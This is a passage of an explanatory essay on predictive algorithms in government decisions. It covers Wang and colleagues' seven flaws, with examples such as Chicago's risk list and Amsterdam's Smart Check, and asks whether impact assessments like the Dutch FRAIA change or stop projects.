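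The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight applications to study closely, including COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They found all seven flaws in each one. The examples in this table come from the cases described earlier, not from their paper.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Chicago found men in danger, but most districts had only officers to send |
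| The target differs from the real goal | Medical costs stood in for the need for care |
| The training data differ from the setting of use | Smart Check learned from suspicious applications and then screened all of them |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | 423 of the 426 people on Chicago's list were not killed that year |
| Technical fixes do not remove differences between groups | Smart Check's bias reversed after the correction |
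| People cannot easily contest the decision | French households were not told that an algorithm had helped select them |
| People adapt to the measure | A French household could avoid correcting its prefilled income to keep its score down |

Wang and colleagues argue that developers cannot easily fix these flaws by redesigning a system. They offer 27 questions that officials or campaigners can ask developers. These go further than the official forms because a poor answer counts against the project, while one in an impact assessment often has no consequence.

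Eight selected cases cannot show that every such system has all seven flaws, and Wang and colleagues have stated their claim more carefully over time. In 2022 they argued that their concerns made the practice "presumptively illegitimate". In the 2024 journal version, they argue that the concerns cause it to "fail on its own terms", meaning it does not deliver the benefits its supporters promise.

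The definition also excludes several systems with a threat frame. CNAF's and Amsterdam's systems estimated whether a file already contained a problem rather than predicting a future one, and ICE's tool did not use machine learning. Several of the flaws still apply to these systems, so a regulator who adopted the idea should not limit it to forecasts.

### Compared with what?

The most obvious reply is that officials share many of these flaws. They misjudge people, rely on poor proxies and often can't explain a hunch. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that simple statistical rules often predict at least as well as trained clinicians. A review of 136 studies, published in 2000, found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) revisits this debate and cites a later review covering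 fifty-six years of research. Liu and colleagues cite a related argument that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people.

This is a strong argument against rejecting a model and keeping a worse procedure. It does not show which target to choose, because such studies compare how well people and formulas predict an outcome that a researcher has already picked. For example, a formula may find overpayments better than caseworkers do, but that is not evidence that the office should look for overpayments.

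A fixed rule, such as serving families with young children first, may also be the alternative to a score. Claimants can understand and contest such a rule more easily than a score, though it will pass over some people in greater need.

Prediction can also serve people with a claim to assistance. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) uses German data on long-term unemployment to compare the benefits of improving predictions and expanding an office's capacity to help. A developer who had to justify a model would need this kind of comparison, since the money might do more good if spent on hiring staff.

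The presumption against prediction seems reasonable when a flag leads to a demand for repayment, but too broad when it leads to an offer of work, as in READI. The burden of proof should probably rise with the harm a wrongful flag does. Officials should also have to justify the procedure a model would replace. Otherwise, the presumption will keep bad procedures in place just because they are already in use.

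All four critics later joined Liu and colleagues in arguing that systems should be judged by what their interventions achieve. This standard gives developers a way to meet the burden of proof. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes a milder step, a set of questions to help teams discuss whether a prediction task is legitimate and record their reasoning.

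### What completed assessments have changed

The best-documented trial of these forms took place in the Netherlands, where 15 government organizations used the IAMA, known in English as FRAIA. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from their experience. According to Privacy-Web's summary of the results, many participants were sceptical at first but came to value the discussion between legal, ethical and technical staff. Some found the process slow and some of the questions less relevant.

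In the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action* (2024), two of the people involved said that participants were "always positively surprised". This is encouraging but weak evidence that the form changes projects, because Utrecht University both developed the IAMA and helped run the trial, and a team can enjoy a discussion and then build what it had already planned. The form can also be used on algorithms already in operation, when the organization has spent the money and stopping is harder.

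Amsterdam is a clearer test, though only one case. The written reviews let Smart Check through, and only the pilot's results stopped it.

Private employers publish even less. New York City requires companies that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers and found audits from 18. Because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

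The people affected have had little part in most of these procedures. The first version of the IAMA suggests a citizen panel and an interest group for only one of its four parts, while legal advisers and project leaders take part in all four. The Turing Institute's more demanding proposal to the Council of Europe, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), would have teams reflect on their own position before deciding how to involve others, and then let rights-holders help revise the project. This could expose a frame that everyone on the team shares. But the template for the preliminary risk analysis alone is more than 130 pages long, and few municipal offices would complete it carefully.

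No one seems to have published a count of how many projects an assessment has stopped or redirected. A count would be hard to make, because agencies mostly publish assessments of systems they went on to use. If 100 teams started a form and 20 dropped their projects when asked why they needed an algorithm, a register might list the 80 approved systems and have no record of the other 20.

The Commission could use its draft to collect better evidence. It has invited organizations to try the questionnaire on one of their own systems, and it could ask each to record what they changed, which targets they considered and whether they dropped the project.
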